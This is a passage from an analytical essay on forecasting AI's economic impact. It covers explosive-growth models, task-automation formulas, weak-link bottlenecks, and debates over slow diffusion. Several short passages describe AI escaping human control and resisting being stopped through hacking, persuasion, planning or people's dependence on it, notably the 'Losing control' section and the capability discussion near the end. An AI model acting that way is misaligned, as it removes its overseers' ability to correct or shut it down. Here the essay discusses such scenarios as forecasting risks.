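**Materials** are harder to assess. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. They also cite the human body as evidence that capable machines can be made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. But an economy that doubled every year would not have the decades that past economies had to find substitutes, so a shortage could slow growth temporarily without ending it.

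The energy limit also affects how short the doubling time could become. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that it could fall to hours before energy ran out. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and sunlight could power about 10^14, so the number of robots could grow a billionfold. But the energy use of the physical economy as a whole could grow only 1,000 to 10,000 times. If three doublings halve the doubling time, a thousandfold expansion shortens it from one year to about five weeks, and a 10,000-fold expansion shortens it to about two and a half weeks. Weeks therefore seem a more reasonable lower limit than hours. They are also closer to the biological example that Davidson and Hadshar call conservative, a rat population, which can double in about six weeks.

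### Objections to the models

**No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year.** China sustained about 10% while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replies that an objection based on lack of precedent would have been wrong before, since growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were both outside the range people had seen until then. This is a good answer to the claim that 30% is impossible, but not a reason to expect 30% soon.

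Computers, electricity and cars also did not raise long-run growth in rich countries. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes a typical new technology unlikely to cause explosive growth. They think AI that could replace workers would be an exception, because none of those inventions let an economy accumulate labour as it accumulates capital.

If explosive growth were near, some part of the economy should already show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for such signs and ran them on American data up to 2014. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two implied that it would arrive around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not his probability for the second half of the century. The data are too old to show anything about today's AI.

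**Governments could restrict AI**, for example by limiting the training of large models or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be large and AI would keep getting cheaper to train. They compare this with Britain's bans on skilled workers and machinery leaving the country, which smugglers got around from the 1780s until Britain repealed them in the 1840s. However, Britain was trying to keep its machines from foreigners while using them at home, so its failure is weak evidence about whether countries would restrict AI within their own borders.

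Davidson argues that a single country without restrictions would be enough. It eventually would be, but that could take a long time. If a country with a tenth of world output grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, world growth would start below 6% and take about 16 years to reach 25%.

Second Thoughts imagines robots avoiding regulation by settling on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where there are no permits and no jobs to protect. The population starts at ten thousand robots, doubles every year and then every six months, and reaches ten trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is right, but the scenario assumes that robots could maintain an entire industrial economy without supplies from Earth.

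**Experiments and construction take time.** AI can't make a patient respond to a drug faster, and builders still need time to finish a power station after someone designs it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers could use simulations, reanalyse old data and plan each experiment far more carefully. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise their estimate of the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade by a further factor of ten, and they still expect AI to supply it.

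They also argue that slow fields wouldn't prevent a century of progress *on average* if mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. This makes the reference point easier to reach but less impressive. Two hundred years of progress in mathematics and none in medicine would average a century, but most people would hardly notice the change. Anyone who uses this reference point should say which fields it has to include.

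Erdil and Besiroglu added construction delays of a few years to their model and found that growth fell only slightly. They also note that China's economy has briefly grown by about 15% a year, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be only twice as fast, and AI would help to achieve it. But China could copy equipment that already existed elsewhere, while an economy growing by 30% a year would have to design much of its own.

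**People might not want so much more.** If population hardly grows, 30% growth means each person consumes almost 30% more every year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would multiply output many times without any new products. People might still insist on human teachers or therapists, much as they watch human chess players even though computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think this preference would affect perhaps 5% to 10% of today's tasks, too few to prevent explosive growth. If AI systems could own property, their purchases would count as output too, and the economy could grow explosively without making people richer.

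Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and call each one unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. Yet they give explosive growth only about an even chance this century, assuming that AI able to do nearly all jobs arrives. Small doubts can add up. If nine independent obstacles each had a 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that none would is only 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are linked, because AI capable enough to get around one would probably get around others, and this raises the chance of avoiding them all. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth at more than one third under a similar assumption. Neither estimate supports treating explosive growth as a floor, even for someone who is sure that such AI is coming.

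### Losing control without fast growth

Silver's level 10 covers AI taking control from humans. Second Thoughts says the only earlier event at this level was the rise of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists losing control of superhuman AI among the extreme risks of automating AI research.

This could happen with no unusual growth beforehand. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, on what he expects: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Explosive growth could also happen while people stay in charge. A forecaster therefore needs separate probabilities for the two, and can't treat a low upper bound on growth as evidence that AI is safe.

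### Ceilings and markers

The 30% growth rate used to mark explosive growth is a reference point, not an upper limit. The model that gives 30% growth when AI workers cost $15,000 gives almost 50% when they cost $7,500. A century of progress in a decade is also only a reference point, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario gives three centuries.

Energy limits how far the industrial explosion could go, and that limit can serve as an upper reference point. Physical production on Earth could grow about 10,000-fold at most, unless people learned to make more with the same energy. The value of what people produce could grow further, because a better medicine or film doesn't have to use more energy than a worse one.

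Loss of humanity's dominant position is level 10, the top of Silver's scale, so saying that AI will reach at most level 10 rules nothing out. A more useful claim is that AI will stay below level 10 until some date, which requires an argument that people will keep control until then.

For nearer dates, doubling time gives a lower ceiling than energy does. Suppose a forecaster is confident that factories able to run and copy themselves without people won't exist before 2035, that they will make up at most a tenth of world industry when they first appear, and that they will need at least a year to double. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, they could double eight times by 2040 and become 256 times as large. If the rest of industry stayed the same size, total industrial output would be about 27 times its 2035 level. She could use that as her ceiling for 2040 if the chance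 that at least one of her assumptions is wrong is no larger than the chance of error she accepts.

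## Working out what AI would have to do at each level

A forecast that AI's impact will be as large as the internet's also implies something about what AI will be able to do and how many people will use it. These implications are easier to check early than an effect on productivity, which may take decades to appear. For smaller impacts, a forecaster can use a short formula to work backwards from the size of the effect to what AI would have to do. For larger impacts the formula fails, and what AI would have to do depends on how many tasks still need people.

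### The share of tasks and the saving on each

The formula multiplies two numbers:

productivity gain ≈ share of output that comes from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

The gain is in total factor productivity, and economists know the formula as a version of *Hulten's theorem*. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied it to AI and concluded that the effect would be modest. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated the paper in 2024, and his inputs describe AI as researchers had measured it by then:

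- AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy.
- Using AI would pay for itself within ten years in 23% of that work, which leaves tasks that produce about 4.6% of output.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by about 14.4%.

The gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.53%, because the experiments behind the 27% figure covered easy-to-learn tasks, and AI would later have to handle harder ones.

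Each of these inputs can change. The 27% is an average from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. The 23% comes from research on image recognition, where a company often has to build a separate system for each use. A general chatbot costs much less to apply to a new task. *AI Economics*, a 2026 blog post, multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those tasks where it is worth using, labour's share of the cost and the productivity gain per task. Separating these four factors makes it easier to see which one a critic is changing.

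*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1. Over ten years, their estimate adds up to about 7%. At Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, AI would have to affect half of all output to produce that gain, about eleven times the share he assumed.

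Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, give a newer figure for how much work AI might eventually affect. They consider an AI that could do anything a remote worker does with a computer, and they assume this covers half of all labour. Workers receive about two-thirds of national income, so this cognitive work accounts for about a third of national income. The table applies different savings to different amounts of work.

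| Work that AI affects | Pay for it, as a share of output | Saving on that pay | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate for ten years | 2.5% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Everything he thought AI could help with | 10.6% | 27% | 2.9% |
| All cognitive work, in Jones and Tonetti's sense | 33% | 27% | 9% |
| The same, with a larger saving | 33% | 50% | 17% |

The last two rows show what the formula gives if AI spreads to all cognitive work, but they are not a forecast that this will happen within ten years. They show that Acemoglu's low estimate depends much more on how little work he expected AI to affect than on how much he expected it to save.

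### What an internet-sized impact requires

The working figure for an internet-sized impact is a 10% gain in output per hour over ten years, with a range of 6% to 14%. The share of output that AI would have to affect is the gain divided by the cost saving.

| Average cost saving | For a 6% gain | For a 10% gain | For a 14% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | 67% | 93% |
| 25% | 24% | 40% | 56% |
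| 50% | 12% | 20% | 28% |

With a saving of 25%, AI has to affect tasks that produce 40% of output by value. This is an average over the whole economy, including firms that never adopt AI. If only firms that produce 60% of output adopt it, AI has to affect tasks that produce two-thirds of their output.

The true requirement is probably lower than 40%, because the formula gives total factor productivity, while the working figure is for output per hour. Higher productivity makes new buildings and machines worth buying, which raises output per hour further. With the usual weight of one third for capital, a 6.6% rise in total factor productivity eventually becomes a 10% rise in output per hour, so AI would have to affect only about 26% of output. Firms might not finish investing within ten years, so the requirement is between 26% and 40%.

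The same adjustment turns Aghion and Bunel's estimate into a gain of about 11% in output per hour, and Acemoglu's into about 1%. So economists who used much the same method in the same year disagreed about whether AI's impact would be as large as the internet's or a tenth as large.

A 10% gain would be hard to achieve. If cognitive work accounts for a third of output, AI would have to save 30% of the cost of every cognitive job in the country, or 60% of the cost of half of them. With full investment, saving 20% on all of them would be enough.

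Savings of this size depend heavily on whether people have to check the results. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a report. If AI drafts it instantly but she needs 40 minutes to find and correct the mistakes, the AI saves a third of her time, not counting what the AI costs. If the draft needs no checking, the AI saves nearly all of her time. A fairly small improvement in reliability can therefore greatly increase savings if it lets the firm stop checking.

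### Why the formula can't reach the Industrial Revolution

The formula can produce a gain of at most 100%, or a doubling, when AI makes every task free. The Industrial Revolution multiplied world output per person by about 14.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. If the cost of everything falls by 10%, the same resources produce 11% more, close to the formula's 10%. If the cost of everything falls by 90%, the same resources produce ten times as much, a gain of 900%, but the formula gives 90%.

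A better formula would fix the arithmetic, but a single round of savings would still raise output only once, while an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution's requires a lasting rise in growth of at least 1.3 percentage points a year. Suppose AI makes everything in the economy 25% cheaper to produce. The same resources then produce a third more, which is enough to add 1.3 points to annual growth for about 22 years. After that, growth returns to its old rate unless AI brings further savings.

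Acemoglu's abstract says his result holds so long as AI works through cost savings and productivity improvements in particular tasks. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, especially research. It suggests that even a mild change, in which more scientific fields make discoveries with large amounts of computing, could double productivity growth. The objection is fair against anyone who cites 0.66% as a ceiling on everything AI could do, but it gives no reason to doubt the formula as an estimate of what AI assistants will save in ordinary work.

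### Bottleneck tasks and weak links

When AI makes some tasks very cheap, the effect on output depends on how well those tasks can replace the others. Suppose an insurance company employs ten clerks and ten inspectors, and every claim needs an hour of paperwork and an hour of inspecting the damage. If AI does all the paperwork for free and the clerks leave, the company still handles the same number of claims, because it has the same number of inspectors. If the clerks retrain as inspectors, it handles twice as many. It can't handle more than that, however good or cheap the AI becomes, because every claim still needs an hour of inspection, which is the *bottleneck task*.

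Real companies have slightly more freedom to vary the mix of tasks. An AI that studies photographs of the damage might let each inspector spend less time on site. Economists measure this freedom with the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, as in the insurance example. At one or above, no task is essential, and output becomes infinite if even one task becomes infinitely productive. Between zero and one, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if one task becomes infinitely productive. Jones and Tonetti call these essential tasks *weak links*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, though the rest of the machine was among the most advanced ever built.

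Jones and Tonetti derive how much output rises when a group of tasks becomes free:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of output that now goes to pay for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which they set at 0.3. If AI did half of all tasks by value at no cost, *s* would be 0.5 and output would be multiplied by 2^0.43, an increase of only about 35%.

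This calculation holds the amount of every other task constant, so the people who used to do the free tasks add nothing to output afterwards. Jones and Tonetti point out elsewhere in the paper that automation concentrates workers on the remaining tasks and makes the economy more productive. If freed workers and their equipment all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output rises by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). The table shows both extremes, using an elasticity of 0.3.

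| Tasks that become free | Share of output | Output if freed workers do nothing | Output if they all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times as high | 1.03 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| All but 5% of tasks | 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The true effect would be between the two columns, nearer the lower figure at first and nearer the higher one after people had retrained. Some former accountants would make poor electricians, so the higher figure is an upper limit. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and neither can the workers it frees.

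Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19% from replacing all cognitive labour, a figure calculated in an essay by Jones. The post puts cognitive labour at half of all economic inputs, which gives 19% only if the elasticity is 0.2. A share of one third gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.3. Both calculations leave out whatever the replaced workers do next, so 19% is too low to use as a ceiling for a change that takes decades.

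The elasticity matters even more than what the workers do. If it were 0.75, making all cognitive work free would multiply output by 3.4 even if nobody changed jobs. Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for a low value. First, estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which they treat as an upper bound, mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Second, although a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, the share of income that goes to computers fell from around 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

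The evidence from computers is strong for the kind of computing companies have had until now, but weaker for AI that can do new kinds of work. Cheaper chips made calculation cheaper, but an office that already had enough calculation still needed someone to decide what to do with the result. If AI can make that decision too, the list of free tasks grows and *s* rises, while the elasticity stays the same. In the table, going from a third of tasks to 95% matters far more than any plausible change in the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5.

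### When nearly every task is automated

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines already did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that period, American income per person kept growing at close to its long-run average of 2% a year. Automating a large share of the remaining tasks could therefore just continue the pattern of the past 70 years. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, so the economy has to keep automating tasks just to maintain its growth rate.

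Jones and Tonetti consider what happens in the long run if 5% of tasks can never be automated. Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Output rises considerably as machines take over the other 95%, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%. They assume people improve at these tasks by 0.5% a year, which is slower than today's growth.

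So if AI did 95% of tasks and nearly everyone moved into the remaining work, it might match the total gain of the Industrial Revolution without permanently raising the growth rate. If machines eventually do 100% of tasks, growth explodes, as in the growth model with automated labour. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth may or may not explode. Jones and Tonetti found examples of both.

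They also simulated the path to these outcomes, including the effect of automation on research. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

These dates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate what share of tasks machines did in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". Across American business, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that gap would fall to 0.1 percentage points. The forecasts have also changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an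 earlier draft, which predicted that output would be just 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies to a talk by Jones and to the same research. In the fastest scenario described there, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because they expect automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The two disagree about when AI will be able to do the last tasks. Someone who thinks a single general system will soon learn nearly every job can accept the weak-link formula and still predict explosive growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones agrees that growth would accelerate if the vast majority of weak links were automated, and thinks this requirement delays the large gains.

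A forecaster can therefore ask which tasks will still need people in, say, 2045, and what share of output will be spent on those tasks. A list of the tasks AI can already do is much less informative, because even a long one is compatible with almost any result in the table.

### How much research AI would have to do

AI could have a lasting effect on growth through research, without automating the whole economy, because each discovery can raise productivity everywhere. Total factor productivity in American business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. Doubling that rate, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* suggests, would add 1.2 percentage points, and investment would bring the effect on growth in output per hour to about 1.8 points. If this lasted and spread to the rest of the world, it would be Industrial-Revolution-sized on the weakest reading of that term.

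Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Together, these figures imply productivity growth of about 1.3% a year, close to the rate Jones and Tonetti measured. Doubling that rate would require research effort to grow by about 8% a year, which means doubling every nine years instead of every 18.

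Growth of 8% is far below the 25-fold yearly increase in AI researchers that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, but it has to continue indefinitely, and research has weak links of its own. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Suppose AI makes half of all research tasks free, and scientists move to the other half. With an elasticity of 0.3, this is equivalent to having 2.7 times as much research effort. Productivity would eventually be about 38% higher, a larger effect than the internet's, but this is still a level effect because the boost to growth ends.

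To have a lasting effect on growth, AI would have to keep taking over research tasks or keep getting better at nearly all of them. It would have to choose worthwhile questions, design experiments and interpret surprising results, not only help scientists write papers and code. People or machines would also have to run the experiments.

Medicine could be an exception, because it can benefit people without raising economic output. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life. An AI that added another 36 years to life expectancy would match the Industrial Revolution on that measure, even if it worked only in biology and economic growth hardly changed.

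### From level to capability

The table combines these results. Each row describes an ability and what else would have to happen for it to have the stated effect.

| What AI can do | What else has to happen | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Give reliable help with some office tasks | Firms use it wherever it pays, and people check the results | Less than internet-sized: a productivity gain of roughly 1% to 3% |
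| Work unsupervised across most office occupations | Most firms reorganise, and the people it replaces find other work | Internet-sized or larger: from about 10% to about 80% |
| Automate research | AI does nearly all research tasks, and laboratories and factories keep up | Industrial-Revolution-sized, if the faster progress lasts |
| Control robots that can do most physical work, as well as the above | Robots become cheap, and their owners reinvest much of what they produce | Industrial-Revolution-sized within decades, or explosive growth |
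| Act beyond human control | People lose the ability to correct or stop it | Level 10, whatever happens to output |

The upper figure for office work, a gain of about 80%, assumes that AI does all cognitive work for free and that everyone it replaces moves to other tasks. This is far below the 14-fold gain of the Industrial Revolution. An AI without a body leaves about half of today's labour to people, which limits how much total output can grow. The largest economic effects therefore require robots, unless AI research raises human workers' productivity enough to make up for the lack of robots.

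A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that robots which build more robots would need access to materials and the ability to correct errors without human help, but not human-level adaptability. A factory full of narrow machines might expand very quickly even if the machines couldn't do other kinds of work, such as running a kindergarten.

AI also doesn't have to pass through the rows in order. It might automate much of mathematics before it can reliably book a business trip. A harmful effect can also require much less ability than a beneficial one of the same size. Jones argues that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. AI would have to improve almost every part of the financial system to make it ten times as productive, but someone might be able to shut it down with just an AI that is superhuman at software engineering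 and finds one serious flaw. Jones gives the hacking of a virology laboratory as another example.

For that reason, the last row has no minimum for jobs or output. An AI that escaped human control would need some way to keep people from stopping it. It might be better than people at hacking, persuasion or planning, or people might depend on it too much to switch it off. None of these requires it to be able to do manual work such as rewiring a house.

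### Newman's three conditions

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, describes a different route to level 10 on the Technological Richter Scale, in which AI doesn't have to take control from anyone. He sets three conditions:

1. AI systems can do practically anything that people can do, at least as fast and as well, including work that depends on judgement, taste and style.
2. Robots can do the same, or nearly so, for physical tasks.
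3. Advances in materials, manufacturing and related technologies expand what people can do in the physical world and reduce the damage to the environment.

Meeting the condition about judgement and taste would remove the weak links in office work, and meeting the one about robots would remove most of the others. The condition about materials concerns resources rather than workers. An economy with unlimited labour and today's technology would soon run short of energy and land. Newman expects AI to help meet this condition by speeding up research, so it may depend on the other two.

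He argues that past inventions had a limited effect because people whose jobs were automated moved to jobs that hadn't been. At some point AI could learn new jobs faster than people can, leaving them nowhere to move. In terms of the table on weak links, freed workers could no longer raise output by moving to the remaining tasks, because there would hardly be any.

Newman accepts that regulation, politics and other bottlenecks will hold AI back, but only "for a while". He doesn't expect his conditions to be met within the next few years, but he thinks there is a strong case that they will be within 50 years, and possibly much sooner, because AI has come so far since 1975.

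A reader objected that AI isn't becoming more adaptable in the way the argument needs. When it can't do a task, users usually can't teach it and have to wait for a newer model. The reader's father wanted to transcribe handwritten documents. GPT-4o, released in 2024, produced gibberish, while Gemini 3, released in late 2025, did it well enough to be useful. The newer model was more capable, but he hadn't taught it the task. Having to wait matters less if new models keep arriving quickly and covering more tasks. But where developers have little data to train on, which the reader suggests may be the case in medicine, tasks could remain weak links long after AI had mastered the rest.

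### Earlier guesses about which advances would matter

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attempted a similar exercise before ChatGPT appeared, matching advances in AI to their three levels. They meant the advances as examples, not predictions.

They thought the spread of existing technology might be enough for narrowly transformative AI. Surveillance systems could permanently change policing and the power of the state, and swarms of armed drones could permanently change war. They noted that the outcome for surveillance depended more on politics than on technical progress. Both technologies have spread since then, but it is too early to tell whether either has met their test of causing a change that nobody could reverse.

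They named two candidates for the middle level, where they had placed electricity. One was *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to make decisions from records of past decisions instead of by trial and error. A hospital could train such a system on old patient files without experimenting on patients. They thought it might automate decisions from start to finish in business, healthcare and robotics. The other was the continued growth of language models, which they expected to let people operate machines in ordinary language. In a footnote, they said AI researchers would probably find the second candidate more plausible.

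The language guess has done much better. Millions of people now give computers instructions in plain sentences, and Jones and Tonetti describe language models that increasingly write code in place of software engineers. Offline reinforcement learning has had no comparable success as a separate product. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve decision-making largely by applying it to language models, so two routes that looked separate have partly merged. This supports the guess about the technology, but it doesn't show that language models belong at the same level as electricity, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main sign of that level was a rise in productivity throughout the economy.

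For radically transformative AI, they imagined systems that combine a language interface with a powerful decision-making engine and, after repeated improvement with human help, could together replace most current jobs. They also suggested that AI might automate enough of science to speed it up as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They stressed that many separate services could do this as well as a single human-level machine. Today's language models that use software tools resemble the combination they described. Judging by the bottleneck calculations, though, replacing "most" jobs would probably not be enough for a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. If AI did 60% of all tasks for free and everyone else moved to the remaining 40%, output would rise to about 3.7 times its previous level, roughly a quarter of the Industrial Revolution's 14-fold increase.

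## Testing the arguments for a low ceiling and for a high floor

People who set a low ceiling on AI's impact usually argue from how earlier technologies spread, while people who set a high floor argue from what AI can already do. Many of these arguments are good evidence about how fast AI will change the economy, but weak evidence about how much.

### Evans's ceiling at the internet

In a 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Benedict Evans said his most controversial opinion was that AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones, but no bigger. He compares AI today with the internet in 1997, when people were excited but most of it didn't work yet.

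Evans argues mainly from history. Since 1800, each new technology has eliminated some jobs and created others that nobody foresaw. The number of accountants kept growing as they adopted adding machines, mainframes and spreadsheets. He asks whether there is any reason in principle why AI should be different. He also expects companies to adopt AI slowly, because selling software to a large company typically takes about 18 months, and replacing most of its systems might take three to ten years.

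The history of jobs can't support a ceiling at the internet, because people have kept finding new work since the Industrial Revolution began, even as output per person rose about 14-fold. If AI follows the same pattern, its impact could be as large as the internet's or the whole Industrial Revolution's. Steve Newman's answer to Evans's question is that AI may eventually learn new jobs faster than people can, which no earlier machine did. Slow sales affect only when the impact arrives.

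To argue that AI will be only as big as the internet, rather than at least as big, Evans needs a reason why AI won't improve much beyond what an internet-sized impact requires. But he has admitted that nobody knows how much better language models could get, and he titled one of his November 2025 slides "Another platform shift, or more?" A platform shift is the industry's term for a change like the one from PCs to smartphones, and his slides from May 2026 still treat AI as one.

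Another of his arguments counts against any ceiling. He told Lenny's Newsletter that nobody in 1997 would have thought the internet could affect taxi drivers, and then Uber changed their whole industry. If we can't tell in advance which jobs a technology will affect, we can't set a ceiling by adding up those effects.

Evans may not mean his claim as a measurement, since he said it isn't productive to ask whether AI is 20% or 100% bigger than the internet. But an impact 100% bigger would raise output per hour by about 20% over ten years, well above the 6% to 14% for an internet-sized impact. It is fairer to treat his claim as a central guess that AI will be one more platform on which other companies build products.

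### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, using their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. They expect the later stages to depend on progress in the earlier ones, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. Their argument for slow change goes like this:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, not when developers build it.
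2. Using it well takes time, because firms need dependable products, new ways of working and often new rules.
3. Better AI can't remove these delays, since their causes lie outside the technology.
4. AI's effects will therefore take decades to arrive, even if models improve quickly.

Most of AI's economic benefits depend on its use, but harm can come much faster. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument, that society can build up its defences. According to them, the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A ceiling based on the speed of adoption therefore applies to output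 and wages, but not to catastrophes.

There is good evidence that using AI well takes time. Prospect gives two examples. Systems for predicting sepsis often fail in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes two delays from testing AI in the real world. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

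The best reply is that future AI might need much less of this testing. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a general-purpose assistant could send emails and book flights straight away, well enough that people wanted to use it. He said this would "definitely be a big shift" because developers would have had to overcome about half a dozen barriers, including cost and unreliability. Such an assistant would be evidence against slow diffusion long before any effect appeared in productivity statistics.

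Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they accept that it has a real cause. Early internet users had to wait for computers to get cheaper, while people can now try a new AI model as soon as they hear about it. They think this immediate access speeds up diffusion only slightly, because people still take a long time to change their habits, and organisations take even longer.

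Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better AI can't remove the delays is the easiest to doubt. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the disagreement depends on *recursive self-improvement*, or AI building better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that self-improvement wouldn't remove bottlenecks outside the AI. For example, air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. They also call the thesis a very weak claim, almost a tautology. If it is weak enough to cover both electricity and the internet, it can't show that AI will have less impact than either.

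Robin Hanson argues from economic history alone that AI, as a general-purpose technology (GPT), will bring change slowly. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recalls the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when enthusiasts said a new economy had made the old rules obsolete. Economists who had studied steam, electricity and PCs replied that such technologies take decades to have a large impact, because firms have to reorganise and invest in whatever else the technology needs. Hanson defines a large impact as a noticeable change in economic growth or the share of people who work. He thinks the economists were basically right about the internet and expects the same of AI.

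He writes partly from experience, since he worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he believed the hype then. He identifies earlier booms in both share prices and enthusiasm for automation that ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and expects the current one to end soon. But a crash is poor evidence about a technology's eventual impact, since the internet kept spreading after 2000.

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, knows this history and still expects generative AI to have an effect faster, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that creating economic value takes much more than that, and that many people have found it hard. His answer is fair, but his evidence comes from only a few technologies, and the length of each delay depends on the start date chosen for the technology. None of those technologies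 could help managers redesign a company. One reader of Hanson's post suggests that AI might eventually do some of that work, though not soon.

### A limit on the date, not the final size

Suppose AI will eventually double output per hour, with the gain spread evenly over the hundred years from 2026. Output per hour would be about 10% higher by 2036, an internet-sized gain, and 100% higher by 2126. An internet-sized ceiling would therefore be right for 2036, but if it were set with no date, it would be too low by a factor of ten.

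Hanson thinks transformative AI will probably come eventually, unless falling population stops innovation first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that, if past trends continue, the world economy is likely to go through a transition within the next few centuries and may then double every few months or faster. So he expects AI to have little impact in the near future, but possibly a larger one than the Industrial Revolution later.

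Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop either. In the guide, they compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their account seems to lead within a few decades to AI that can replace people in much of what they do, and that "normal" is the wrong word for this. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI could eventually change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. These critics could accept a fairly low ceiling for the next ten years,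 but they object to one with no end date.

A limit on the final size of AI's impact needs a different argument. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that because no earlier technology pushed growth past 3% a year, people need strong evidence before they expect AI to do much more. This is a sensible starting point for an ordinary invention, but those technologies all still needed human workers, so the ceiling depends on how much work will always need people.

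### Office work that may keep needing people

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that AI's impact has a limit that better AI alone can't remove. They chose software because the profession has adopted AI exceptionally fast and faces very few regulations. They divide its work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. AI has taken over much of the building, but people still do most of the deciding and delivering. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

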